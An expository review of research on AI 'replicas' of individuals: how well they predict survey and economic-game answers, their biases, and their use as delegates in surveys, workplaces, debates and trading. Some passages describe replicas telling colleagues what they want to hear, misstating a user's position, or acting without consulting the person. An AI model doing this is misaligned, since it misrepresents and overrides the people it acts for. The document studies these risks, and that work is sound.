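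Replicas don't always reproduce well-known effects, however. Zhang and Ma tested replicas on 16 such effects from the Twin-2K-500 data, and each of the six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. One task shows people an arbitrary number and then asks how many countries there are in Africa. People's guesses drift towards the number, but replicas on one model answered 54, the correct figure, 99.95% of the time. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of replicas refused on the five models with reported rates. A model's training data may include both the bias and the right answer, and in these tasks the replicas usually gave the right answer.

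Hindsight is a related problem. Zhang and Ma used a Covid pandemic survey and varied the date and the events they described to the model. This changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point on three of four models, although the models usually recognised the dates. A model trained on accounts of how the pandemic went may have difficulty answering as someone who didn't yet know.

No one has shown a reliable fix. Zhang and Ma suspect that companies train models to be helpful and correct, which would suppress human mistakes. They propose tests with invented facts that no model can have read. A builder can check for the problem more simply. For Ruth, the owner of the garden centre, the test could include a few offers whose true cost takes tedious arithmetic to work out. If she misjudges several and her replica gets them all right, its accuracy makes it a worse replica of her.

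### Approved answers and political lean

Replicas also seem to choose socially acceptable answers more often than people do. The Columbia group call the mega-study's evidence for this descriptive, but they found that replicas' answers tracked individuals significantly less well on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. A direct test would ask replicas and people anonymously about behaviour such as littering or not voting, and compare their answers.

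The researchers found two other leanings. Replicas gave more favorable answers about people than real people did, and were more likely to call others fair and trustworthy and to support paying taxes for everyone's healthcare. Their answers were also more favorable to technology, with greater acceptance of hiring algorithms and lower ratings of how intrusive targeted advertising is. The researchers count replicas' under-reporting of time on Netflix and TikTok as part of this second leaning, but it could just as well be another case of replicas giving the respectable answer. The researchers identified these themes after seeing the results, so a new study should test them.

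Park and colleagues tested for a partisan lean on 92 questions whose answers go with ideology. Demographic replicas were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal and full-record replicas 0.01 too conservative, both close to zero. This contradicts the mega-study less than it seems to, because these figures are net leans, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. The full-record replicas can therefore be politically balanced overall and still miss the average on a typical question by 0.16 standard deviations. The mega-study's leanings also don't follow party lines, since a person of any party may trust an algorithm.

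The two studies partly agree where they overlap. On an index from −1 to 1 of whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful, the Stanford participants scored −0.16 and their full-record replicas −0.05. Survey replicas were much too trusting at 0.12, while interview replicas were too cynical at −0.24, perhaps because so much of the interview is about debts, illness and arrests. No type of replica was noticeably more confident in science than the participants, but the Stanford study had no questions about hiring algorithms or targeted advertising.

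### Who gets the worst replicas

A distortion can also affect some people more than others. The Columbia group trained a statistical model to predict each replica's accuracy from the demographics of the person it was modeled on. Replicas were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

The Stanford gaps are fairly small once replicas have a full record. The table shows the gap in GSS accuracy, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-predicted groups. The last column gives the corresponding gap for people's own consistency.

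| Grouping | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political views | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The record reduces the first three gaps and widens the one for religious attendance. Replicas were least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and people with household incomes under $10,000, regardless of the record. Park and colleagues report that these groups also changed their answers most, which makes inconsistent answers a more likely explanation than bias in the model.

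These results offer limited reassurance. Only about 24 of the Stanford participants hadn't finished high school, and randomly shuffling participants' education levels can produce a gap as large as 2.7 points. The income comparison groups together everyone with an income of $25,000 or more, so it can't show whether replicas are more accurate for the rich than for the middle class.

The studies' results also differ for political moderates, whose replicas were the most accurate at Columbia, while at Stanford their full-record replicas were the least accurate. The scoring may explain the difference, since Columbia gave partial credit, which favours people who answer near the middle of the scale. Stanford counted only exact matches, which doesn't favour them, and its moderates were among the people whose answers changed most. Anyone checking for unequal accuracy should therefore try more than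 one scoring method before deciding which group's replicas are less accurate.

### Whether a replica's test score means the same thing

Researchers and employers often use personality scores to compare people. Suppose a questionnaire measures openness with statements about art and abstract ideas. People who love art may be only slightly more likely to enjoy abstract ideas. If a model treats the two interests as nearly the same, a person and a replica can both score 4 out of 5 from different patterns of answers.

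Zhang and Ma tested for this in two steps. They first checked whether the statements fall into the same five groups, one for each Big Five trait, among replicas as among people. Then they checked whether each statement is as strongly tied to the rest of its group among replicas as among people, a property called metric invariance. Without it, a difference between a human score and a replica's score may reflect how the model's answers to the statements are related rather than a difference in personality.

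On the first questionnaire, replicas often reproduced the five groups, and those built on one model did so with every record. But none of the four models achieved metric invariance with any record. More than half of the statements differed significantly between replicas and people in how strongly they were tied to their groups, and the ties were often stronger among the replicas. These differences were most common in neuroticism and openness. Richer records improved the predicted scores but didn't correct the differences. On a second questionnaire, fewer than half of the statements differed, but this was a weaker test because the people's own answers didn't form five clean groups.

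Some of the extra strength may arise because replicas answer more consistently than people do. In the Stanford data, replicas with interviews or survey answers scored 0.90 to 0.92 on a standard index of internal consistency for the statements about a trait, while people scored 0.84. Park and colleagues attribute this to replicas' lack of random error and don't count it as a distortion. That seems fair for the index, but a lack of random error wouldn't explain why the differences concentrate in particular traits.

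Zhang and Ma advise treating a replica's personality score as one model's prediction of the person's score, not as a measurement that can replace it. An employer who ranked some applicants by their own scores and absent applicants by their replicas' scores would be comparing people on two different scales.

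## From predicted answers to what the person wants

Suppose a replica correctly predicted every survey answer its source person would give. Anyone could then find out what Ruth, the garden-centre owner, would say about suppliers, politics or her brother without asking her. A market researcher would need nothing more. Someone acting for Ruth would have excellent evidence, but would still have to decide which answers to follow, because some would conflict.

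In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A perfect replica of one of these people would give both answers, and we still wouldn't know which bet the person wanted.

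People also make mistakes about themselves. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, participants predicted how upset they would be about missing a bonus, and expected to mind less if a fair coin toss had decided it. The original paper, *When Fairness Matters Less Than We Expect* (Cooney, Gilbert and Wilson, 2016), found that fairness makes less difference to how people feel than they predict. A replica that correctly predicts a person's expectation would therefore reproduce their mistake about their own feelings.

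Perfect prediction would in one sense be enough if "every answer" included what Ruth would say after a month of studying her accounts and thinking about them. That answer would be her considered preference, or at least the nearest thing to it that anyone could obtain. But the Stanford and Columbia tests score replicas only on what people say when a question appears on a screen.

### What Ruth says, orders and would want

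Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which others infer from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models' own principles and decisions. It links stated preferences to ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, and revealed preferences to choices made under constraints and trade-offs. A third kind, the considered preference, is close to what the economist John Harsanyi called "true preferences" in 1977, meaning what a person would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to choosing.

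Ruth tells her interviewer that she would rather buy from local growers, but over the past year she has placed nine in ten of her orders with a cheaper wholesaler abroad. She doesn't know that the wholesaler's shrubs die twice as often as the local ones, which cancels the saving. If she knew and thought it over, she would buy shrubs locally and everything else from the wholesaler. A replica could correctly predict both her statement and her next order, but a delegate that followed either one would still buy some plants from the wrong supplier.

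The shop owner's orders may not be a better guide to what she wants than her statement, even though she spent money on them. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions under which choices are a poor guide to people's real interests: defaults that take effect because nobody chose, complexity, lack of experience, marketing, and trade-offs between now and later. Several of these could apply to a shop owner who reorders from last year's list in a busy week.

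A replica may have facts that the person lacks, as the mega-study's replicas did about bank fees. That doesn't make its choices the person's considered preferences, which depend on how that particular person would react to learning about a fee. The replica's choices may instead be those of a well-informed stranger.

This may not matter for market research. Kinzinger and Hartmann accept that every replica loses something of the person and ask only that it behave as a similar person could. Ruth needs more than that from a replica that orders her stock, because a similar person might buy different shrubs.

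### Five decisions with real money

The best evidence of a gap between answers and choices comes from the economic games in the Stanford study. Participants made five decisions, knowing that one of the games would determine a bonus:

- In the dictator game, they divided $5 between themselves and another participant.
- As first mover in the trust game, they could send some of $3 to a partner, who received three times that amount.
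- As second mover, they decided how much of the tripled money to return.
- In the public goods game, each of four people put some of $4 into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and shared equally.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got $6 each and two defectors $4 each. If only one defected, the defector got $8 and the cooperator $2.

The table compares replicas' choices with people's. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

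| Basis of the prediction | Average error | Correlation over a person's five choices | Correlation across people within a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Sample average for everyone | 0.28 | — | — |
| The person, two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The difference between average errors of 0.27 and 0.29 could be due to chance. The correlation over a person's five choices fell significantly, from 0.56 to 0.45, but a replica can score well on that measure just by predicting larger sums in the games that usually draw them. The last column shows whether replicas could tell generous people from less generous ones in the same game. The richer record helped a little here, though 0.11 is still far below the 0.44 that people's own earlier choices achieve.

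The prisoner's dilemma probably explains why richer replicas did better on one measure and worse on others. Among participants, 64% cooperated. Demographic replicas cooperated 98% of the time, so they must have been right about roughly 63% of people. Replicas with interviews and survey answers cooperated 70% of the time, much closer to the human rate, but their correlation with individual choices was only 0.04 because they mostly misidentified who would defect. On those figures they would be right about 57% of the time. Averaged over five games, this drop in accuracy adds about 0.012 to the error, nearly all of the rise from 0.274 to 0.287 before rounding.

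Park and colleagues suspect that interviews miss how people's values turn into behaviour. They cite research in which the prospect of a good reputation raised generosity more among fairly selfish people than among generous ones. Two people who behave alike in public may therefore behave differently in an anonymous game, and their life stories may not show which of them is more selfish.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study doesn't test it, and there are more ordinary explanations. The interviews rarely contained anything relevant to the games. In a subsample of 200, people made the same choice on both occasions only 53% of the time. Where the record held little relevant information, the replicas stayed close to the choices the model makes with no information about anyone.

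| Average choice | No personal information | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent in the trust game | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Share put in the common pot | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 70% | 64% |

This makes "hyper-rationality", the researchers' name for the distortion in the games, a little misleading, because the replicas seem to have been choosing middling amounts more than working out what would earn the most. A player who cared only about money would put nothing in the common pot, while the replicas put in about half. The pot alone contributes (0.74 − 0.56) / 5, or 0.036, of the full-record replicas' excess rationality of 0.043. In the trust game, sending everything earned the most, because partners returned 47% of the tripled sum on average, but the replicas sent less than people did.

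Park and colleagues propose adding a questionnaire on social value orientation, which asks people how they would divide hypothetical sums of money between themselves and others. If that substantially improved the predictions, it would mean that what people say is good evidence of what they do, but the interviewer had asked the wrong questions. If it didn't, the case for a real gap between what people say and what they do would be stronger.

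Even perfect predictions of a person's choices in the games would not establish what that person wants. A man who keeps all $5 may be short of cash that week, or may think the other participant doesn't exist. He may also wish he were more generous.

### Would you buy this?

Shopping is closer to what a delegate might do. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) used the 40 purchase questions in Twin-2K-500, in which participants see a product and its price and say whether they would buy it. They aimed to find which of a person's several hundred recorded answers bear on such decisions and give the model only those.

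A language model read 20 of the purchase questions and proposed six traits that might matter. The researchers tested each trait on 20 participants by checking whether evidence about it made predictions more accurate. Only restraint in spending and a liking for distinctive brands passed. The replica received the seven recorded answers relevant to these two traits, along with written rules for using them. Under these rules, for example, a person who avoids popular brands should be less drawn to a clearly mainstream product.

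The researchers then predicted the answers of 30 other participants about 20 other products. The small model was right 57.3% of the time with the full record and 62.3% with the seven answers and the rules. Measured against the same people's answers in a later survey wave, its accuracy was 55.8% with the full record and 62.6% with the seven answers and the rules. Three other models, given the full record, scored between 58.6% and 60.8%, and none was detectably better than the small model with its seven answers. When the researchers substituted two of the rejected traits, accuracy fell to about the same level as with the full record. Choosing the evidence well therefore improved accuracy, but it remained below the 85% rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

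Another check suggests that less of the gain came from information about the individual. Deng and colleagues trained a simple decision tree on the first 20 participants' purchase answers, using scores for the two traits and facts about the products. It was right 68.5% of the time, and still right 65.2% of the time when they gave it a randomly chosen participant's trait scores instead of the right person's. Most of its accuracy therefore came from patterns in which products people tend to buy, and the right person's scores added about three percentage points. Even with the wrong person's scores, the tree was more accurate than the language model given the right person's answers. The tree had the advantage of training directly on other people's answers, but its result shows that many purchase predictions can be correct without any information about the buyer.

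The method also failed to carry over to Twin-2K-500's questions on cognitive biases, where none of the nine proposed traits detectably improved predictions compared with using no personal information. The purchase questions about fruit juice were hypothetical, so even a perfect score would show only that the method can predict what people say they would buy.

### Words for an audience

Much of any record is what the person said to particular people. A nurse may write to her manager that she is happy to take the weekend shift, and to her sister that she is dreading it. A replica built only from her work emails will agree to work weekends. People may also give an interviewer the answers they think respectable, even when they know the interviewer is an AI, as participants in the Stanford study did.

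Collecting messages to several audiences helps the builder see where the messages differ. But the private version isn't necessarily the true one. The nurse may complain to her sister because complaining is what they do together, and may really want to be a colleague who helps out. Someone who speaks more kindly in public than he feels might well prefer a delegate that keeps to the public version, though only he can say which version he would endorse.

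### Habits, constraints and adaptive preferences

A purchase history shows what someone bought given their income, their local shops and their habits. A man who has taken the bus to work for ten years may love buses, or may be unable to afford a car. In either case, a replica could correctly predict that he will take the bus tomorrow. His reason starts to matter when he gets a pay rise, because he might then buy a car if he had taken the bus only for lack of money.

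Constraints can also change what people say they want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive when they shift to fit what is available without the person choosing to change them, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. A replica trained on the widows' own words would report that they were in good health.

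This is hard to correct for because some adaptation is healthy. A woman who loses her hearing and comes to prefer gardening to concerts hasn't deceived herself, and she would be right to object if a delegate kept buying her concert tickets. A delegate also has to respect constraints, since the bus passenger doesn't want a car he can't pay for.

Elster's account suggests that a preference that merely follows the available options should reverse when the options change, whereas one learned from experience should survive. The builder can check by asking the living person the same question with the constraint removed ("if both cost the same, which would you take?") and adding the answer to the record. The answer is hypothetical, but it is better evidence of what the person wants than ten more years of bus tickets bought under the constraint.

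### A record has a last day

The Stanford interviews date from the summer of 2024, and the researchers scored the replicas only against answers from that summer. If a participant has since had a child, lost a job or left a church, the replica doesn't reflect the change. Patients' wishes about treatment can also change during an illness.

Most survey attitudes change slowly. Hout and Hastings also used their panels, which surveyed people every two years, to estimate how stable people's underlying views are once random inconsistency is removed. A score of 1 means no change in how people rank relative to one another. Stability over two years was at least 0.92 for two-thirds of the 121 test questions that Park and colleagues could match to these estimates, so a two-year-old record is probably still useful for most of those questions.

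An old record is riskier. If stability is 0.92 over two years and change continues at the same rate, stability falls to 0.92⁵, or 0.66, after ten. This projection is rough, because people may change a lot after a divorce and hardly at all in quiet years. Relative to people's own consistency, replicas were no worse on the questions with lower stability, but a retest two weeks later doesn't measure how fast a replica goes out of date. To measure that, someone would have to question the 1,052 participants again and score the 2024 replicas against their new answers.

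### Questions the person never faced

Nobody has ever asked Ruth to sell the garden centre. Her record contains thousands of words about the business, and if her replica is asked whether she would sell, it will answer as fluently as it answers any other question, perhaps by combining her age, her tiredness in January and what owners of small firms usually do.

Inference of this kind has some value. A friend would guess the same way, and the Stanford replicas did better than guessing the most common answer, by a larger margin than direct retrieval could explain. The probabilities they gave for their answers were also well calibrated, meaning that answers they rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time.

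However, calibration is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The demographic replicas were also well calibrated, although their forecasts were barely more informative than the sample's overall distribution of answers. If 70% of people like Ruth would sell, her replica could report a 70% chance that she would sell. That forecast would be accurate for the group without being based on anything Ruth herself has thought.

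### Preferences that don't exist yet

There may be no existing preference to find. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often work out what they prefer when asked, and that how they are asked affects the result. This would explain the reversals with the bets, since setting a price draws attention to the amount of money and choosing draws attention to the odds.

In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others. The arbitrary number influenced the general level of the offers, but students still valued the goods consistently relative to one another, pricing better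 wine above ordinary wine.

Some preferences exist before anyone asks about them, such as a vegetarian's dislike of bacon. Twin-2K-500 participants repeated most of their purchase answers, but that doesn't prove they had those preferences before the first question, since people may remember what they said and stick to it.

If Ruth has no view yet about selling the business, her replica can at best predict the view she would form, which could depend on whether her accountant or a property developer raises the subject. A delegate that accepts an offer before she has formed a view has made the decision for her. This hardly matters for a familiar purchase under £50, but it is a good reason to stop and ask her before selling the business.

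### When the person meets the replica

A replica can also influence the preference it is supposed to predict. If Ruth reads her replica's prediction that she would refuse an offer, she may look harder for the offer's faults. If she then refuses, the replica's builder will count the prediction as correct.

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each named an important decision between two options, such as medical school or engineering, and said which option they preferred so far. Participants answered questions about their lives and hopes, then supplied a photograph and a voice recording. For most of them, software aged the face by 30 years and cloned the voice, and a language model played an older self who had taken one of the options. The model presented each path as having turned out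 well. Conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes. A control group thought about their decision in their usual way.

After meeting an older self for each option, 34.2% of participants changed their choice, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Another group also met an older self who had followed a third path that the system invented, such as becoming a bioengineering professor. In that group, 20.0% chose the invented path, while 2.7% of the control group chose something outside their original two options.

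These are large changes for a short conversation, but the comparison favours the avatars. The control group never received a third suggestion or spent seven minutes talking to anyone about the decision, so the result doesn't show that an aged face and a cloned voice achieved more than a written note would have. The abstract says that meeting a single older self significantly increased shifts towards that option, but the p-values were 0.068 and 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers measured intentions straight afterwards, not what people went on to do, and those who switched had weaker intentions to follow through.

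The older selves were also invented futures, which nobody could score for accuracy, so we can't conclude from the experiment that an ordinary replica's prediction would influence people as much. But the experiment does show that a simulated self can change a choice without any evidence that it is right. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that a careers service with commercial partners could show clients vivid futures only in jobs with those partners. They recommend presenting several paths, labelling them as hypothetical, and letting users flag or edit whatever feels wrong.

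### Letting the person correct it

Users' corrections could also test whether a replica predicts what they want. Ruth would first answer, say, 80 questions about what her delegate should do, without seeing any predictions. The builder would then give her the facts she lacked, such as how many shrubs died, and a week to think. She would then go through the questions again, accepting or correcting her replica's predictions on 40 chosen at random and answering the other 40 unaided. Three months later she would answer all 80 once more, without seeing any predictions or being reminded of her earlier answers.

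Suppose she accepts 28 of the 40 predictions and corrects 12. After three months, 25 of the acceptances and eight of the corrections still stand. She therefore has a settled view on 33 questions, and the replica was right about 25 of them, or 76%. She has changed her mind on the other seven, so she had no settled want for the replica to predict.

The eight lasting corrections are the most informative. Some will be cases where the replica failed to predict even her first answer. But if it predicted her first answer correctly in five of the eight, then in those five it predicted what she would say but not what she wanted. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted all five as successes.

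The 40 questions without predictions show how much the replica swayed her. If she agrees with it on 28 of the questions where she saw its answer and on 24 of the others, the extra four agreements may be due to its influence. With 40 questions in each half, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so researchers would have to pool results from many people to measure the effect.

Lasting answers can still be wrong, because adaptive preferences may last for decades and Ruth may defend a correction out of stubbornness. It would help to ask her for a reason each time and to repeat a few questions with a constraint removed. The builder can add the lasting corrections to the record, with her reasons, and tell the delegate to refer anything resembling the seven unsettled questions back to her.

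## Letting a replica act for a living person

A person can let a replica answer surveys, reply to colleagues, join debates or spend money. The more the person hands over, the more it matters that the replica is right and that the person can find out what it did and undo it.

### Answering a survey

A researcher who already holds people's records might hope to question fewer of them next time and use replicas for the rest. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, worked out how many people this would save without making the results less precise. They used prediction-powered inference, a statistical method in which replicas' answers never count as people's. The researcher questions some of the people, runs replicas of everyone, and combines the results:

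estimate = λ × (replicas' average for the people not asked) + average of (answer − λ × replica's answer) for the people asked

The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the replicas, to 1. The second half of the formula corrects the replicas' average error, however large it is. Even with an unlimited supply of replicas, the researcher can leave out at most a share ρ² of the people, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their replicas' answers. That limit is a quarter of the sample at a correlation of 0.5 and 1% at a correlation of 0.1.

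To replace individual participants in an experiment, replicas have to predict who will answer higher or lower than others in the same condition. Wang and colleagues tested this by correlating replicas' answers with people's answers within each condition. Across 12 experiments on judgement in the Twin-2K-500 data, the median correlation was 0.028. In one experiment, changing how the question framed the same choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and replicas' answers by 0.94, but the correlation was 0.003. The replicas could not have replaced individual participants in that experiment, even though the average shifts were similar.

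The highest correlation was 0.26, so replicas could reduce the number of participants needed by at most 6.7%. A study that has recruited only 90% of its planned participants needs a correlation of √0.1, or about 0.32, for replicas to compensate for the missing 10%. Wang and colleagues simulated this shortfall 500 times for each experiment at its actual sample size, and the replicas never compensated for it.

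They also tried the models on how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, an easier subject because a person's party is directly relevant to it. The best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.22, and the largest saving was about 7%.

Better replicas could probably save more than these results suggest. The Twin-2K-500 replicas ran on a small model, and their records had little to do with the experiments. Park and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.64 for underlying attitudes, which would allow a saving of up to 41%, though the correlation for the answers people tick is lower. Neither calculation includes the cost of collecting the records. Wang and colleagues still think replicas could be useful for trying out questionnaires and choosing which ideas to test on people.

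### Answering colleagues

*From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) proposes a "twin agent" for times when colleagues can't reach an expert, such as when she is on a plane. This replica tells them what she knows and how she would probably see a problem. It must never impersonate her or commit her to anything, and the paper counts a convincing impersonation as a failure.

Suppose Tom asks the twin agent of Priya, an engineer on leave, whether she would mind an earlier launch date, and is surprised when it replies that she wouldn't. He can't tell from the reply alone which of three explanations is right. The agent's record of Priya may be incomplete, which Andersson and Elmqvist call a schema gap. Tom may have misjudged her, which they call an epistemic gap. Or the model may have invented the answer or told Tom what he wanted to hear, which they call a model artifact.

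Andersson and Elmqvist conclude that colleagues cannot learn when a twin agent is likely to be wrong, because they have no independent access to the person's views. This seems too strong, because Priya will come back from leave. If her colleagues check a sample of the replies with her and keep count of the errors, they will gradually learn which subjects the twin agent handles badly. They may be reluctant to ask, though, since doubting the twin agent can feel like doubting Priya. The proposal comes from design discussions held while building a simulated workplace, and nobody has tested it on real colleagues.

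Its most useful suggestion is to label each reply as something the person wrote or something the model inferred, and to link to the source. If the reply quotes Priya's project brief, Tom can read the brief. If the model only inferred her likely view, he can wait until Monday and ask her.

### Taking part in a group decision

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define what makes a replica a good representative in a group. The obvious standard is that it should say exactly what the person would have said. They find this too strict, because much of a person's wording makes no difference to the result. It can also be too weak, because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion. They judge the replica by the outcome instead:

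shortfall = the largest gap, over the decision procedures considered, between the outcome's expected value with the person taking part and with the replica taking part

The value is what the outcome is worth to the participants. If the shortfall is zero, the replica represents the person perfectly, even if it never uses a phrase the person would use.

To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used records of British groups of three to five people discussing questions such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, each participant criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the sessions of 1,828 participants and had them write criticisms on behalf of 462 others. One man agreed with a wealth tax but warned that the rich would leave if it were too severe. The larger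 model gave the same warning, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

When the fine-tuned models wrote one or all of a group's criticisms, participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, but it fell significantly when models without that training wrote them. However, another model predicted this agreement, and no participant read the new statements. The replicas also worked from each participant's own written opinion. Jarrett and colleagues intend such replicas for simulations, not to replace people who are accountable for a decision.

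Their standard has another weakness. The mediator tended to disregard criticism that differed from the rest, so replacing a single participant changed the statement little, whichever model wrote the criticism. By this standard, a person loses nothing if her replica fails to raise an objection that the mediator would have ignored, but she may still want the others to hear it.

Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), lets people send delegates into real debates. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the statements other agents have proposed, and may propose one itself. A voting rule picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. A user can also choose a debate, in which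 case the agent first interviews them about the topic.

Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each debate were, with 1 meaning the same content. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, although nearly all had substantial notes about their users. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar, at 0.747. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

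This looks like the generic guessing found in survey replicas, but the evidence is indirect. Only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may hold more varied views anyway. A better test would have users write their own opinion before seeing their agent's.

Habermolt's main safeguard is that users can inspect and edit everything, and the site then recalculates the result. Of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that they approved. When a user corrects the notes, the agent writes differently in future, but the opinions it has already submitted don't change, so the more debates it has joined, the more the user has to correct by hand.

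### Buying and selling

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic let its model Claude trade on behalf of employees in its San Francisco office for a week. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees received $100 each. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the agents then closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone.

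Some employees had a stronger model acting for them than others did. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price of about $22, yet participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. The figures come second-hand from a small pilot among Anthropic's own staff, but the disadvantage would be hard for anyone to notice, because people don't see the better deal they could have had.

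The agents worked from wishes their users had just stated, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a replica could infer unstated wishes. It does show that a delegate needs two separate abilities. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, distinguishes competence, the quality of the work, from fidelity to a particular person's judgement. For example, a delegate could choose exactly the shrubs Ruth wants for her garden centre and still overpay for them.

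### Whose word is it?

Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, imagine a designer, Maya, whose replica drafts her replies and attends minor meetings. Her colleagues start treating it as Maya. It accepts deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. If something goes wrong, colleagues may blame Maya because the replica acted as her. The company that supplied the replica may deny responsibility because the model adapted to her data.

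It helps if Maya reads every message before it goes out, but people sometimes approve messages that they later disown. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found users who regretted sending personal messages the model had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Severe cases of the problems they studied were rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The users who regretted their messages could have stopped them, but a delegate that sends its own messages removes that chance.

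Sharma and colleagues also give the example of someone who wants to protect a forest but has little time, so she asks an AI to write her comment on a planned development. If the comment misstates her position, the planners will have no reason to doubt it and will count her on the wrong side, and she may never find out.

Bonagiri and colleagues want anyone affected by an act to be able to tell whether it came from the person, the replica, someone using the replica's help, or an institution relying on its output. Knowing this wouldn't settle who is responsible, but it would make it possible to decide. A reasonable division is to hold Maya responsible for acts within limits that she chose and her clients could see, and the supplier responsible when the replica exceeds them. This is fair only if she was free to refuse the replica. An employer who requires one should bear more responsibility.

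### What people gain from delegates

People take no part in most of the decisions that affect them because they don't have time. Low and colleagues point out that AI mediators don't solve this, because participants still have to read, write and return to the discussion. A replica acting as a delegate can participate while its user is at work, or on behalf of someone who could never attend a meeting.

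Delegates could also let people express finer choices than an election does. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and each participant judged about 33 of the 2,211 possible pairs. Models trained on the choices of half the participants predicted those of the other half, and the best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually predicted choices better than the assumption that everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side.

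The models were given only facts such as age, education and political leaning, so they were not full replicas. Two people with the same facts would get the same vote. Still, it is often fairer to compare a delegate's vote with no vote at all than with a careful vote by someone who has read all 67 policies.

A delegate could also vote for what is good for the person rather than what the person would choose. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) calls such a system a trustee and argues that researchers should consider its benefits as well as its risks. A trustee might vote for a pension reform that its user would oppose today but be glad of at 70. But comparing its votes with the user's own answers would no longer show whether it is working as intended, so she would lose her main way of checking it.

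That check is an advantage of delegates over human representatives. A user can read the notes behind a delegate's vote, correct them and withdraw the vote, none of which she can do with a member of parliament. How useful this is depends on whether she ever reads the notes.

### When to act without asking

A delegate can always stop and ask, so the useful question is when asking is worth the trouble. Let c be the cost of asking, L the loss from a wrong act and p the probability that the delegate is wrong. It should act unasked only when

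p × L < c, which means L < c / p

| Accuracy | Error rate | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3% (common answer) | 40.7% | 2.5 × c |
| 72.8% (best prompted Stanford replica) | 27.2% | 3.7 × c |
| 95% | 5% | 20 × c |
| 99% | 1% | 100 × c |

If asking Ruth a question takes £3 worth of her time, a delegate that is right 72.8% of the time may act without asking her only when a mistake would cost her less than about £11. For a delegate that always gave the most common answer, the limit would be about £7, so two hours of interviewing and a long questionnaire have raised it by less than £4.

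The rule assumes that Ruth gives the right answer when asked. If she would get one decision in ten wrong herself, only the delegate's additional errors count against it, and the limit at 72.8% rises to c / (0.272 − 0.1), or 5.8 times c. That still covers little more than small purchases. A delegate becomes much more useful if it can estimate its error rate for each decision and apply the rule with that instead of the average. It could then reorder Ruth's usual compost when it is 99% sure and ask her about an unfamiliar rose.

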